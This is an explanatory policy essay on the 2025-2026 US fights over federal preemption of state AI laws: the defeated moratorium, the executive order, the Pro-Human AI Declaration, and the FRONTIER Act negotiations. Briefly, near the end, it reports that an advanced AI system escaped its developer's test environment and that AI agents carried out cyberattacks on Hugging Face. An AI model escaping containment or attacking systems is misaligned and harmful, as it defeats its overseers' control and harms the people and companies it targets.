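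Cruz also had to contend with a deadline, because Trump wanted to sign the whole bill by July 4. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist quoted in the Maxwell School's *Zhang Weighs In on the AI Moratorium Defeat*, thought the administration may have given up the moratorium to save time. The bill later passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50 and the House by 218 to 214, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. With so few votes to spare, Republican leaders could not risk a long argument over AI. The alliance probably did defeat the moratorium, but its task was easier because the moratorium was a minor clause in a bill that Republicans badly wanted to finish.

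The victory also hurt one member of the coalition. Blackburn had broken a promise to Cruz, who chaired the committee handling her bill to protect children. Joseph Hoefer, a technology lobbyist, said in Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) that this had "frozen whatever momentum was left" behind the bill. A Democratic aide thought the vote had weakened Cruz instead, and that Congress would now have to write federal rules because it had refused to stop the states. By the autumn, though, Republican leaders were working on another ban.

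### The attempt to use the defence bill

In mid-November, House leaders began discussing whether to put preemption in the NDAA. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" on November 18. His AI adviser, David Sacks, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led the effort in Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). The super PAC network Leading the Future committed $10 million to a three-week campaign.

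Someone also leaked a draft executive order that would have the federal government sue states over their AI laws. Leicht, in *The Night Before Preemption*, thought the leak was meant to pressure Congress, since legislators who were happy to leave AI to the states might prefer to write a law themselves if the alternative was lawsuits.

Most of those who had opposed the ban in the summer opposed it again. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on November 25, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). MacKenzie reported for ARI, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, that more than 290 state legislators signed a letter and that unions, faith leaders and whistleblowers sent their own. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted to oppose including any such ban in the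 bill. On the right, Bannon criticised the plan again, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called it "an insult to voters", as NBC News reported in *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*.

On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, though he said he was looking for another. The final bill also left out a measure on chip exports.

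The alliance had an easier job this time. Bullock pointed out that, outside the budget procedure, Republicans would have needed seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster. Members of the defence committees in both chambers also resisted the addition, according to Insurance Journal (2025). They had a large bill to finish and little reason to risk it for somebody else's policy. Leaders never settled on a public text, so supporters could not show wavering members exactly what they would be accepting. Some drafts would have replaced state laws with narrow federal standards, but opponents assumed the final text would be the version they liked least.

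Even so, the second defeat seems to have changed what the industry would offer. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* noted that Nathan Leamer, whose organisation shared major donors with Leading the Future, had endorsed a federal framework that the industry would have considered far too broad six months earlier. It also argued that the industry had used up political capital with Trump, who had endorsed preemption and then looked unable to control his party. An alliance that can only block legislation may still get better terms in the next negotiation if it is willing to negotiate.

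### The executive order and the missing federal rules

Trump signed his order on December 11, nine days after Scalise gave up. A president cannot cancel state laws by decree, so the order relied on lawsuits, federal money and the powers of federal agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to identify "onerous" ones, and states with such laws would lose some of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. This funding condition was much like the one Cruz had failed to get through the Senate.

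The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. It required the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its rules against deceptive business practices override state laws that require AI models to change truthful answers.

Finally, Sacks and the president's science adviser had to draft a law to preempt state rules that conflicted with the administration's policy. The draft had to exempt child safety laws, most rules on data centres, and states' own use of AI. The White House had apparently learned from the summer that child safety advocates were the most dangerous members of the alliance to provoke. But the exemption applied only to the proposed law, so child safety laws could still face lawsuits or lead to funding cuts.

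Frontier safety laws had no exception. The commerce secretary was supposed to look for state laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. That description was broad enough to put SB 53 at risk of a challenge.

The alliance's July victory still had value for California, which enacted SB 53 less than three months later. Under the moratorium, the state might have had to choose between that law and federal grants. But the two victories did not produce a federal frontier safety law, and the alliance had no common proposal for one. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute described the problem in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium’s defeat may signal a new political era*: "It’s easy for all of us to agree on what we don’t want".

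Leicht had warned in November that stalling could stop the industry's plans but would do much less to pass safety rules. He thought safety groups should consider making significant concessions for a deal if they could get one. Bullock also saw an opportunity, since Republicans would have to offer Democrats some real federal policy in return for preemption, but he expected nothing to come of it.

In May 2026 some of the populists moved on to a demand of their own. More than 60 Trump allies asked him to have the government vet AI models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The signatories included Bannon and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for caution about AI. The request was much closer to what AI safety groups wanted than anything the populists had said about the moratorium. But the White House still wanted light regulation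 and an end to most state AI laws, and even officials who favoured testing models had backed away from requiring government approval. Bannon's calls had helped remove one provision from a bill when four Republican votes were enough, but a law on vetting would need 60 senators and probably Trump's signature.

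## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and plans for a mass movement

The groups and individuals who defeated the moratorium on state AI laws had agreed only on what they opposed. In March 2026 several of them, including Encode, the Institute for Family Studies and Steve Bannon, signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of 33 principles they supported. Its organisers hoped it would guide a popular movement, though Leicht had warned AI safety groups six months earlier not to build one.

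### The declaration

The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, brought the signers together. In January it invited about 90 people, including church leaders, union representatives, conservative academics and progressive organisers, to a hotel in New Orleans. None of them knew who else was coming until they arrived, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The coalition wrote the text over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to Hardin's announcement for the Future of Life Institute, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (2026).

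By early December, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) had 908 individual signers and 313 organisations. The individuals include Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA and several Christian groups signed alongside PauseAI and Encode. The number of organisations is less impressive than it looks, because the published list includes many small businesses and names some groups twice, including CeSIA. CeSIA had refused to sign a joint submission that named no specific risk, but this declaration names superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

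The last column of the table counts the principles that deal directly with catastrophic risk, on a fairly generous reading.

| Theme | Principles | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | Humans stay in control and choose what to delegate; they can understand and override AI; no superintelligence without broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support; off-switches; no systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction; independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control; honest accounts of what systems can do | 6 of 7 |
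| Avoiding concentration of power | No AI monopolies; shared prosperity; no bailouts or exemptions from oversight; work on real problems; democratic support for major changes to work and society; no irreversible loss of future options | 1 of 6 |
| Protecting the human experience | No replacing of family, friendship, faith or local ties; no exploiting of children through emotional attachment; no stunting of their development; mental health tests for chatbots before release; labels on AI-generated content; no AI posing as a human or a professional; no addictive design | 0 of 7 |
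| Human agency and liberty | No legal personhood for AI; trustworthy systems; freedom of speech, religion and association; control over personal data; no exploiting of data about mental states; systems that do not enfeeble their users | 0 of 6 |
| Responsibility and accountability | No using AI to escape legal responsibility; liability for developers and deployers; criminal penalties for executives responsible for banned child-targeted systems or catastrophic harm; independent safety standards; no undue company influence over the rules; a way to establish why a system caused harm and who is responsible; professional duties for AI used in health, finance, law or therapy | 1 of 7 |

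Some other principles, such as independent safety standards, could also reduce catastrophic risk, depending on what the standards required. But no principle deals specifically with people who use AI to make a weapon, and the one on testing mainly concerns mental health. The principles also omit the published safety plans and incident reports that California requires under SB 53.

Signing the declaration commits nobody to very much. In the version dated January, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signers agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, and the preamble is the institute's alone. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, was able to sign. The principles contain little about workers, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, attached eight labour policies of its own, beginning with stronger bargaining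 rights. Several principles, such as the labelling rule, are concrete enough to turn into a bill, which is what Stix and Maas recommend. But the principles are not ranked, so the signers have not had to decide which ones they would give up to pass the others.

### The argument over a mass movement

Supporters of a mass movement begin their case with the low turnout at protests against superintelligence. In March 2026 a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy, who ran left-wing outreach for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that conversations among rich technology workers about extinction would never bring out hundreds of people. He expected the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He called these issues symptoms of one disease, a small group of unaccountable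 investors and executives gathering enormous power.

McCoy also thought safety groups needed their allies' votes, because Congress would pass something on AI regardless and whoever had organised would shape it. John Sherman, who runs two groups that warn the public about AI, wants advocates to approach parents and people living near data centres first, and to treat their worries as "side roads" to extinction risk. Supporters also hope a movement would give angry people a better alternative to attacking executives.

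In his September 2025 essay against building a movement, Leicht replies that people join movements for a vague idea and a specific demand, and judge success by whether they get the demand. Changing the demand later feels to them like betrayal. The British campaign to leave the European Union united very different people because it had a single demand, but the UK Independence Party could not transfer that support to other issues afterwards.

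Leicht thinks AI safety is badly suited to a mass movement because the useful policies keep changing. A movement formed to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, or to regulate models above 10²⁵ training operations, would already have an unworkable demand. There is also no visible measure of progress. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could count deaths, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. More modest demands, such as transparency rules, are too dull to rally anyone.

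He therefore also predicted that anti-corporate, environmental or other popular causes would take over the movement, and that its worst members would damage the credibility of safety experts. He expected opponents to expose the movement's funding and use it to dismiss genuine public support as astroturf, a fake grassroots campaign. He preferred a mix of groups that each speak for one constituency, such as young people, workers or artists, and campaign on that constituency's own AI problem.

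Both sides accept that few people will march because of complicated arguments about loss of control. They disagree about whether safety groups can keep any influence over people who march for other reasons.

### Polls, marches and bills

In polls, most people say they approve of a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February, and 69% agreed that superintelligence should stay prohibited until scientists broadly agree it is safe, while 9% disagreed. The institute also asked people to choose between two visions of AI, and 80% of them, including 73% of Trump voters, chose the one with human control. That vision also included protections for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies, so the result is not very informative. A more informative result is that the ban had the lowest agreement of any single principle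 in the institute's summary.

A 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, cited by Transformer, ranked extinction last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked fairly high. Women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, although few women work in AI safety.

The November 2026 elections gave the supporters their best evidence. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most Republicans opposed them too. The economy still mattered most, according to the NBC exit polls reported in Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues* (2026). Earlier polling had ranked AI low among voters' concerns overall, but a voter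 who cares little about AI in general may care a lot about a data centre being built nearby. The declaration does not mention data centres.

Turnout at protests fits the supporters' account less well. In summer 2025, a PauseAI protest in London attracted a few dozen people. On February 28, 2026, PauseAI marched there with Pull the Plug, a new group founded by a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. About 300 people were there at the peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and they complained about data centres, stolen artwork and corporate power as well as extinction. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI.

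The two groups then led separate London marches two weeks apart, over much the same route from the BBC to Downing Street. PauseAI marched on November 21 to demand a pause in advanced AI. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported a turnout of around 1,000. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* gave nearly the same figure, though Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* mentioned only hundreds. The march by Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion on December 5 drew hundreds. Pull the Plug's call to march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and invited climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs.

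So the march with one demand was at least as large as the one with many. Its marchers may still have had many motives, because PauseAI welcomes people with any worry about AI if they support its proposals, as an organiser explained in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Combining broad membership with a narrow agenda lets PauseAI draw on some of the wider anger without taking on every demand.

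The American marches did not show the same growth, and the crowds in both countries were too small to worry a government. Sloan, a writer who joined a march in San Francisco in July, put the crowd in the low hundreds. Torrez (2026) reports in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that only about two dozen people came to a protest at a technology conference there in September.

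Bills, votes or candidates that took their demands from the declaration are hard to find. The nearest cases come from Florida, where Governor Ron DeSantis had proposed an AI Bill of Rights that would have required a parent's consent for children to have accounts with companion chatbots. Humans First, which signed the declaration, lobbied for the bill, and it passed the state senate, but the house speaker refused to hold a vote, as Spitfire News reported. Some opponents objected to age checks and digital identity documents. The declaration avoids that dispute because it doesn't specify how companies would determine a user's age.

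Five days after the declaration's release, the Future of Life Institute announced a partnership with DeSantis's administration to train crisis counsellors and set up a form for reporting harm from AI. Both the bill and the partnership aim to protect people from chatbots rather than from catastrophic risk, as Leicht would have expected.

### Leicht's predictions after fifteen months

The prediction that demands would become outdated has not come true so far. PauseAI has campaigned for a pause since 2023, and neither its demand nor the declaration's ban on superintelligence depends on a particular model or number of operations. Campaigners avoided the problem by keeping their demands general, which leaves others to decide what a pause would cover and how to enforce it.

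Humans First is the best test of whether other causes take over. It grew out of a project that the Center for AI Safety set up. In March 2026 it gathered dozens of conservatives and progressives in a New York church hall to show that AI was above party politics. A month later it became a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise Trump's rally on January 6, 2021. She told the Washington Examiner that the left and right operated too differently for the original idea to work (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026).

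A party faction had taken over the group, much as Leicht feared, but the group kept the safety demand. Humans First organised the May 2026 letter that asked Trump to have the government vet AI models before release. That request is closer to frontier safety than anything Florida did. The group had also become something like what Leicht recommended, an organisation for one constituency, with a leader who said she got involved because of harm to children. The mixed alliance lasted only a month, so this one case supports his alternative more than his claim that safety would be forgotten.

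Safety did get less attention in other campaigns. The campaign group Ekō is seeking a million signatures for the declaration, but its appeal, *Pro Human Declaration* (2026), attacks billionaires, surveillance and propaganda without mentioning superintelligence. Pull the Plug's call for the December march didn't mention superintelligence either. Neither case is exactly a takeover, because safety groups had never controlled Ekō or Pull the Plug.

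Humans First soon faced accusations of astroturfing. Some Trump allies were suspicious because the Center for AI Safety's early funding came from a foundation financed by Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder. One conservative publisher described the group as a repackaged regulatory programme. Kremer answered that she had taken no money from Moskovitz and that the group was already independent when she joined. In September, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) made a similar charge against protests in San Francisco and elsewhere.

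Safety groups ran publicity campaigns that their critics could cite against them. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), in The Philadelphia Inquirer, described the groups recruiting people who made videos about romance novels and technology tips to warn the public about rogue AI. The newspaper Dawn reported that the Future of Life Institute was also spending up to $8 million on advertising in five states.

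The accusation may not have done the damage Leicht expected. He assumed that politicians use protests and phone calls to judge public opinion, and would stop trusting those signals if organisers had arranged them. But politicians also have polls and election results, and no safety group could have staged the opposition to data centres in the exit polls. The accusation is more dangerous for frontier safety rules, which voters rarely mention without prompting.

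His warning about extremists draws on research into radical flanks, the more confrontational groups within a movement. The British research group Social Change Lab studied Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The group was unpopular and declared its own protests a failure, but the researchers credited it with making insulation a far more prominent issue, after which moderate groups won policy changes. Cathy Rogers, who works with the lab, told Transformer that a radical flank can also discredit the whole movement, particularly if its members turn violent. Leicht accepts that radicals sometimes help, as long as the public can tell them apart from the moderates. A single British campaign is weak evidence that either effect would apply to AI.

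In April 2026, after he wrote this, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. Many social media users cheered it, but their comments cannot show whether safety groups lost any access or support because of it.

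Keeping moderates and radicals apart has already proved difficult. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public outreach and parted with him a little over two weeks later, because recordings had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

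## The Great American AI Act and the federal talks of 2026

The Trump administration spent months dismissing warnings that AI could endanger national security, and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. Its attitude changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. As Bullock recounts, the White House issued an executive order calling for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test the hacking abilities of frontier models before release. Senior officials even considered requiring a licence for each model, much like the approval drug companies need for a new medicine.

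On June 12 the administration used its export control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from the public altogether. Bullock was not sure whether the order was wise, because that depended on how serious the vulnerability that prompted it was. He was more troubled that officials had apparently been taken by surprise, had relied on powers not designed for AI, and had given the company no due process.

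This time a proposal was already available, because Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act just over a week before the Fable 5 order. The draft combined federal safety rules for frontier developers with a three-year suspension of state laws on AI development. This was close to the trade Leicht had recommended, and safety groups now had to decide whether to accept it.

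### What the June draft offered

Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium and then tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept some form of preemption. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed because of Mythos. They published a discussion draft, which lets members of Congress collect comments before introducing a bill. Many of its 45 sections dealt with other subjects, such as AI lessons in schools and better labour market data.

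The safety sections assigned most of the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing testing body. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, moved it out of its parent standards agency, and made it close to a regulator. Large frontier developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans and report serious incidents, or face fines. They would also have had to hire an "independent verification organisation", an outside auditor licensed by CAISI. These auditors would have judged whether a company's precautions were good enough, as well as whether it kept its promises.

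The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) described this as turning the best state rules into nationwide standards. The sponsors made the same case in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, writing that protections "that depend on your zip code are not enough". Critics replied that the benefit would be small, since California, New York and Illinois already had similar rules and companies could hardly follow them only in those states.

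Bullock thinks the critics underrated the draft, because it would have let the federal government write detailed regulations. These could have fixed the weaknesses he sees in the California and Illinois laws. The Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for every safety plan, and CAISI could have restricted auditors' conflicts of interest and revoked their licences.

He also argues, partly crediting Leicht, that Congress should start building federal expertise now, even if the first rules are modest. AI may create serious national security risks within ten years, and possibly within two. Only the federal government has the money, staff and constitutional authority to handle them, and no agency can acquire the necessary expertise in a few months. The draft is therefore more valuable than its list of duties suggests, provided that the people running the agency want it to work. Howard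 Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally been sceptical of AI safety.

The draft also had gaps. CAISI could have fined a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but it was unclear what would happen if the auditor found the developer's precautions inadequate. The whistleblower section protected only employees who reported a breach of federal law, and state laws already protected most of them. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix both problems.

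### Which state laws would have fallen

The draft would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempted laws that apply to everyone and, in rather opaque terms, laws about what happens after a company deploys a model. "Development" covered nearly everything before deployment, from choosing what to train a model for to deciding whether it was safe enough to release.

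Some supporters thought this would displace only the three state frontier safety laws. Trahan's office expected the draft to "federalize" those three, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office also expected it to displace AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would not override state laws such as the one in Illinois, which contradicts what Trahan's office expected.

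Opponents expected the draft to preempt far more state laws. On June 18, more than 130 organisations, including unions, musicians' associations and parents' groups, sent congressional leaders a letter asking them to reject it (Demand Progress, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, 2026). They argued that a developer stops a model from doing something dangerous mainly by training it not to. If a state forbids chatbots to explain how to build a biological weapon, a company can comply only by changing how it develops them. By this reasoning, almost any rule about how an AI system behaves also regulates its development.

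The organisations feared that companies would use this argument against laws on child safety, civil rights and fraud. They even cited Arkansas's requirement that self-driving cars be able to cross railways safely. They thought companies could block enforcement without winning in court, because a state attorney general with a small budget might decide not to enforce a law at all if it meant years of litigation against very rich opponents.

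Bullock's interpretation lies between those of the supporters and the opponents. The draft's phrase, "specifically regulating", is narrower than "relating to", which appears in some other preemption laws and would preempt any law with a connection to AI. It is broader than "expressly regulates", a phrase that, in the federal law on spam email, preempts a law only if its text names the forbidden subject. No existing preemption law uses the draft's phrase, so courts would have had no direct precedent.

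He expects courts would have looked at the effect of a state law rather than its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the court held that the sales ban amounted to an order to slaughterhouses. Likewise, a state could not have escaped the AI draft by describing a rule about training as a rule about sales.

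On this test, Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. It would also have displaced a Colorado law and some California privacy rules on automated decisions. He is unsure about the many state laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's. These apply to companies that operate chatbots, but a company might have to change how it trains the model to obey them.

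The opponents were wrong to deny that the ban was narrower than earlier ones, since the 2025 moratorium was much broader. But Bullock's analysis supports their worry about lawsuits. Even a specialist in preemption could not say which child safety laws would survive, so companies had good reason to challenge them in court.

### Accepting, rejecting or amending the deal

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) started its campaign before the draft was public. In May it launched a petition against preemption with Encode, Public Citizen and other groups. It then bought advertisements that highlighted risks to children and civil rights and urged voters in Trahan's district to call her. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* reported that the petition had more than 4,000 signatures. Brad Carson, who runs ARI and founded Public First, said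 that children's advocates, artists and Massachusetts voters all opposed a freeze on state laws.

Other groups took a similar approach with Trahan, warning her in a May letter released by the Tech Oversight Project (2026) that preemption could threaten a Massachusetts law on pornographic deepfakes and several states' rules on designing online products for children. The June draft would probably have left the deepfake law in place, since that law applies to people who spread images, not to developers who train models. But the letter's signers had not seen the final wording, and after the moratorium they had good reason to expect the worst.

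ARI was therefore spending money to oppose the most ambitious frontier safety draft Congress had seen, and its arguments were mostly about its allies' concerns. Leicht thought a broad coalition would have roughly this effect on a safety group. But people who care mainly about catastrophic risk also had good objections to the draft, so ARI wasn't necessarily sacrificing its own cause.

Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework so far but thought that enacting it unchanged would do more harm than good. He worried less about losing existing state laws than about losing those that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. California's SB 53 and its counterparts were meant as a foundation for later laws, and as the risks become harder to deny, states may adopt rules that no legislature would have considered in 2026.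 Preemption was due to end after three years, but Bullock feared that the 2026 compromise might last indefinitely because Congress finds it much harder than the states to pass AI laws.

He also objected on political grounds. The draft threatened child safety laws that had powerful supporters and offered those supporters no child safety rules in return. This hurt the draft's chances as well as the coalition's interests, because a bill that antagonised parents' groups and gave them nothing would be hard to pass.

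The June letter's signers argued that Congress could pass the good parts of the draft separately at any time. That seems too optimistic. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and without preemption he would have had much less reason to support new duties on developers. The signers' stronger complaint was that the draft would not force any company to make a product safe or keep a dangerous one off the market. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

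Leicht wanted safety groups to explore the deal, and Bullock also criticised people who dismissed it without considering it. He warned that without a new law, security agencies would keep handling dangerous models case by case, as they had with Fable 5. He asked the sponsors to narrow the preemption and the critics to either help improve the draft or write a serious alternative.

Most safety groups did not have to choose in public between Bullock's position and outright rejection. The Alliance for Secure AI signed the June letter, but ARI, Encode and the Future of Life Institute did not. We can infer little from this about ARI and Encode, which were already campaigning against preemption elsewhere. Accepting the draft would probably not have produced a law. Obernolte and Trahan were relatively junior, neither seemed to have the support of party leaders, and Bullock expected opposition from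 both parties.

### The FRONTIER Act of July

Seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The new bill dropped the sections on schools and the labour market, along with most of the disputed preemption. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the sponsors rewrote the preemption language in response to critics such as the consumer group Public Knowledge, which then endorsed the bill.

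The table compares the draft and the bill with the minimum demands that a coalition of advocacy groups sent to the Senate in September.

| Subject | June draft | July bill | Coalition's minimum, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating" AI development | Those on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | None; states may go further |
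| Duration of preemption | Three years | No end date | Not applicable |
| Safety standards | Companies write plans; Commerce may set minimum quality | Companies write plans; Commerce must set minimum requirements within 180 days | The government sets binding standards |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors for large developers | Yearly compliance audits for large developers; continuing assessment by licensed auditors for very large ones | Mandatory independent evaluations |
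| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting breaches of federal law | No channel for reporting breaches | Worth attention, but not part of the minimum |
| Money for CAISI | $100 million a year | None in the sponsors' summary | Not mentioned |

Child safety groups gained the most from the rewrite. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) explicitly preserves states' power to protect minors from AI, including through age checks and parental controls. States also keep their general laws, their rules for people and businesses that use AI, and control over what AI their agencies buy.

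For frontier safety groups, the exchange was less favourable. The ban on state rules now covered little except frontier safety, and it no longer expired. The sponsors named SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), although the ban stops states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", which might seem to spare existing duties. States might still have been able to demand a shutdown switch, as SB 1047 did, because that is not a disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report.

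In return, safety groups would have got a federal government with stronger powers. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last for up to 45 days and a final order for 90, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. A company that disobeyed could face fines of $10 million a day.

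The bill would also have restrained the government. A developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. No federal official, including the president, could bypass this procedure to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Under this law, the administration would have had to follow it for the Fable 5 order if it had justified the order on those grounds. These limits gave AI developers a reason to want the bill even if they disliked audits.

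The FRONTIER Act's thresholds depended less on revenue than SB 53's do, so they were less likely to miss a developer with powerful models but few sales. Its middle tier covered developers with more than $50 million in revenue over three years if they had spent at least $1 billion on AI. The licensed auditors were only for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

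The auditors would have had a lot of discretion. They would have judged whether a company's precautions ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and the bill offered no formula for weighing one against the other. If a licensed auditor approved a model that later caused a disaster, victims could have sued the auditor only for wilful misconduct leading to death or serious injury. The bill relied instead on the government to revoke bad auditors' licences. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill the most promising proposal to date because Congress would not be setting technical standards that might soon be out of date.

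Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less enthusiastic. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objected that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers nowhere to report a violation. The July bill was arguably worse for whistleblowers than the June draft.

Bullock had predicted that if the draft clearly displaced only the state frontier laws, an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support it or stay neutral, as would other opponents such as child safety advocates. The July bill nearly met that condition. Public Knowledge responded as he predicted, and Trahan's office reported endorsements from several independent AI safety organisations. But some of the most active groups soon asked for more.

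### The Senate talks and the letter of September 16

Erin Houchin, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office that one of the country's most advanced AI systems broke out of its developer's test environment the week the bill appeared. Later in the summer, attention turned to cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Researchers and executives at AI companies also warned publicly about the dangers of unrestrained progress.

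In September both chambers seemed ready to act. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Five days later, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

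On September 16, ten House members, including Trahan, Obernolte and two other Republicans, wrote to their leaders. They called the recent incidents "warning shots" and pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). They had a focusing event, members of both parties and finished texts, nearly everything Kingdon thought necessary, but they still had to ask the leaders to schedule votes.

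The same day, 20 organisations made three minimum demands in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The government, not the companies, had to set binding safety standards. Independent evaluation of advanced models had to be compulsory. Any federal law had to set minimum standards that states could exceed.

The July bill already met much of the demand for independent evaluation, since every large developer would need an outside audit. It partly met the demand for government standards by requiring Commerce to set minimum requirements for the companies' plans. It clearly did not meet the demand for a floor. The groups addressed their letter to the Senate's negotiators and did not name the House bill, but a senator who read it would have known that copying the FRONTIER Act would not satisfy the groups.

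The coalition behind the September letter was smaller than the one behind the June letter, and its agenda was narrower and much closer to frontier safety. Only eight of the 20 organisations had signed both letters. No union signed in September, and the text contained no demands about jobs. Several specialist safety groups that had not signed in June did so in September, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

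Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed, which is not what Leicht's account would lead one to expect. Both groups care mainly about children and families, yet they agreed that frontier safety should be the minimum and accepted a text that mentioned children's chatbots only among the "other important measures" that deserved attention. But signing a letter required them to give up very little, and a federal floor would also protect the state laws they support. The groups have not yet had to respond to an offer that leaves child safety laws in place but drops the audits, which is the kind of bargain Leicht expects to divide them.

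Public Knowledge signed the September letter even though it supported the July bill. Perhaps it found the bill acceptable but preferred a floor. If other signers thought the same way, they might have settled for less than their stated minimum in a serious negotiation.

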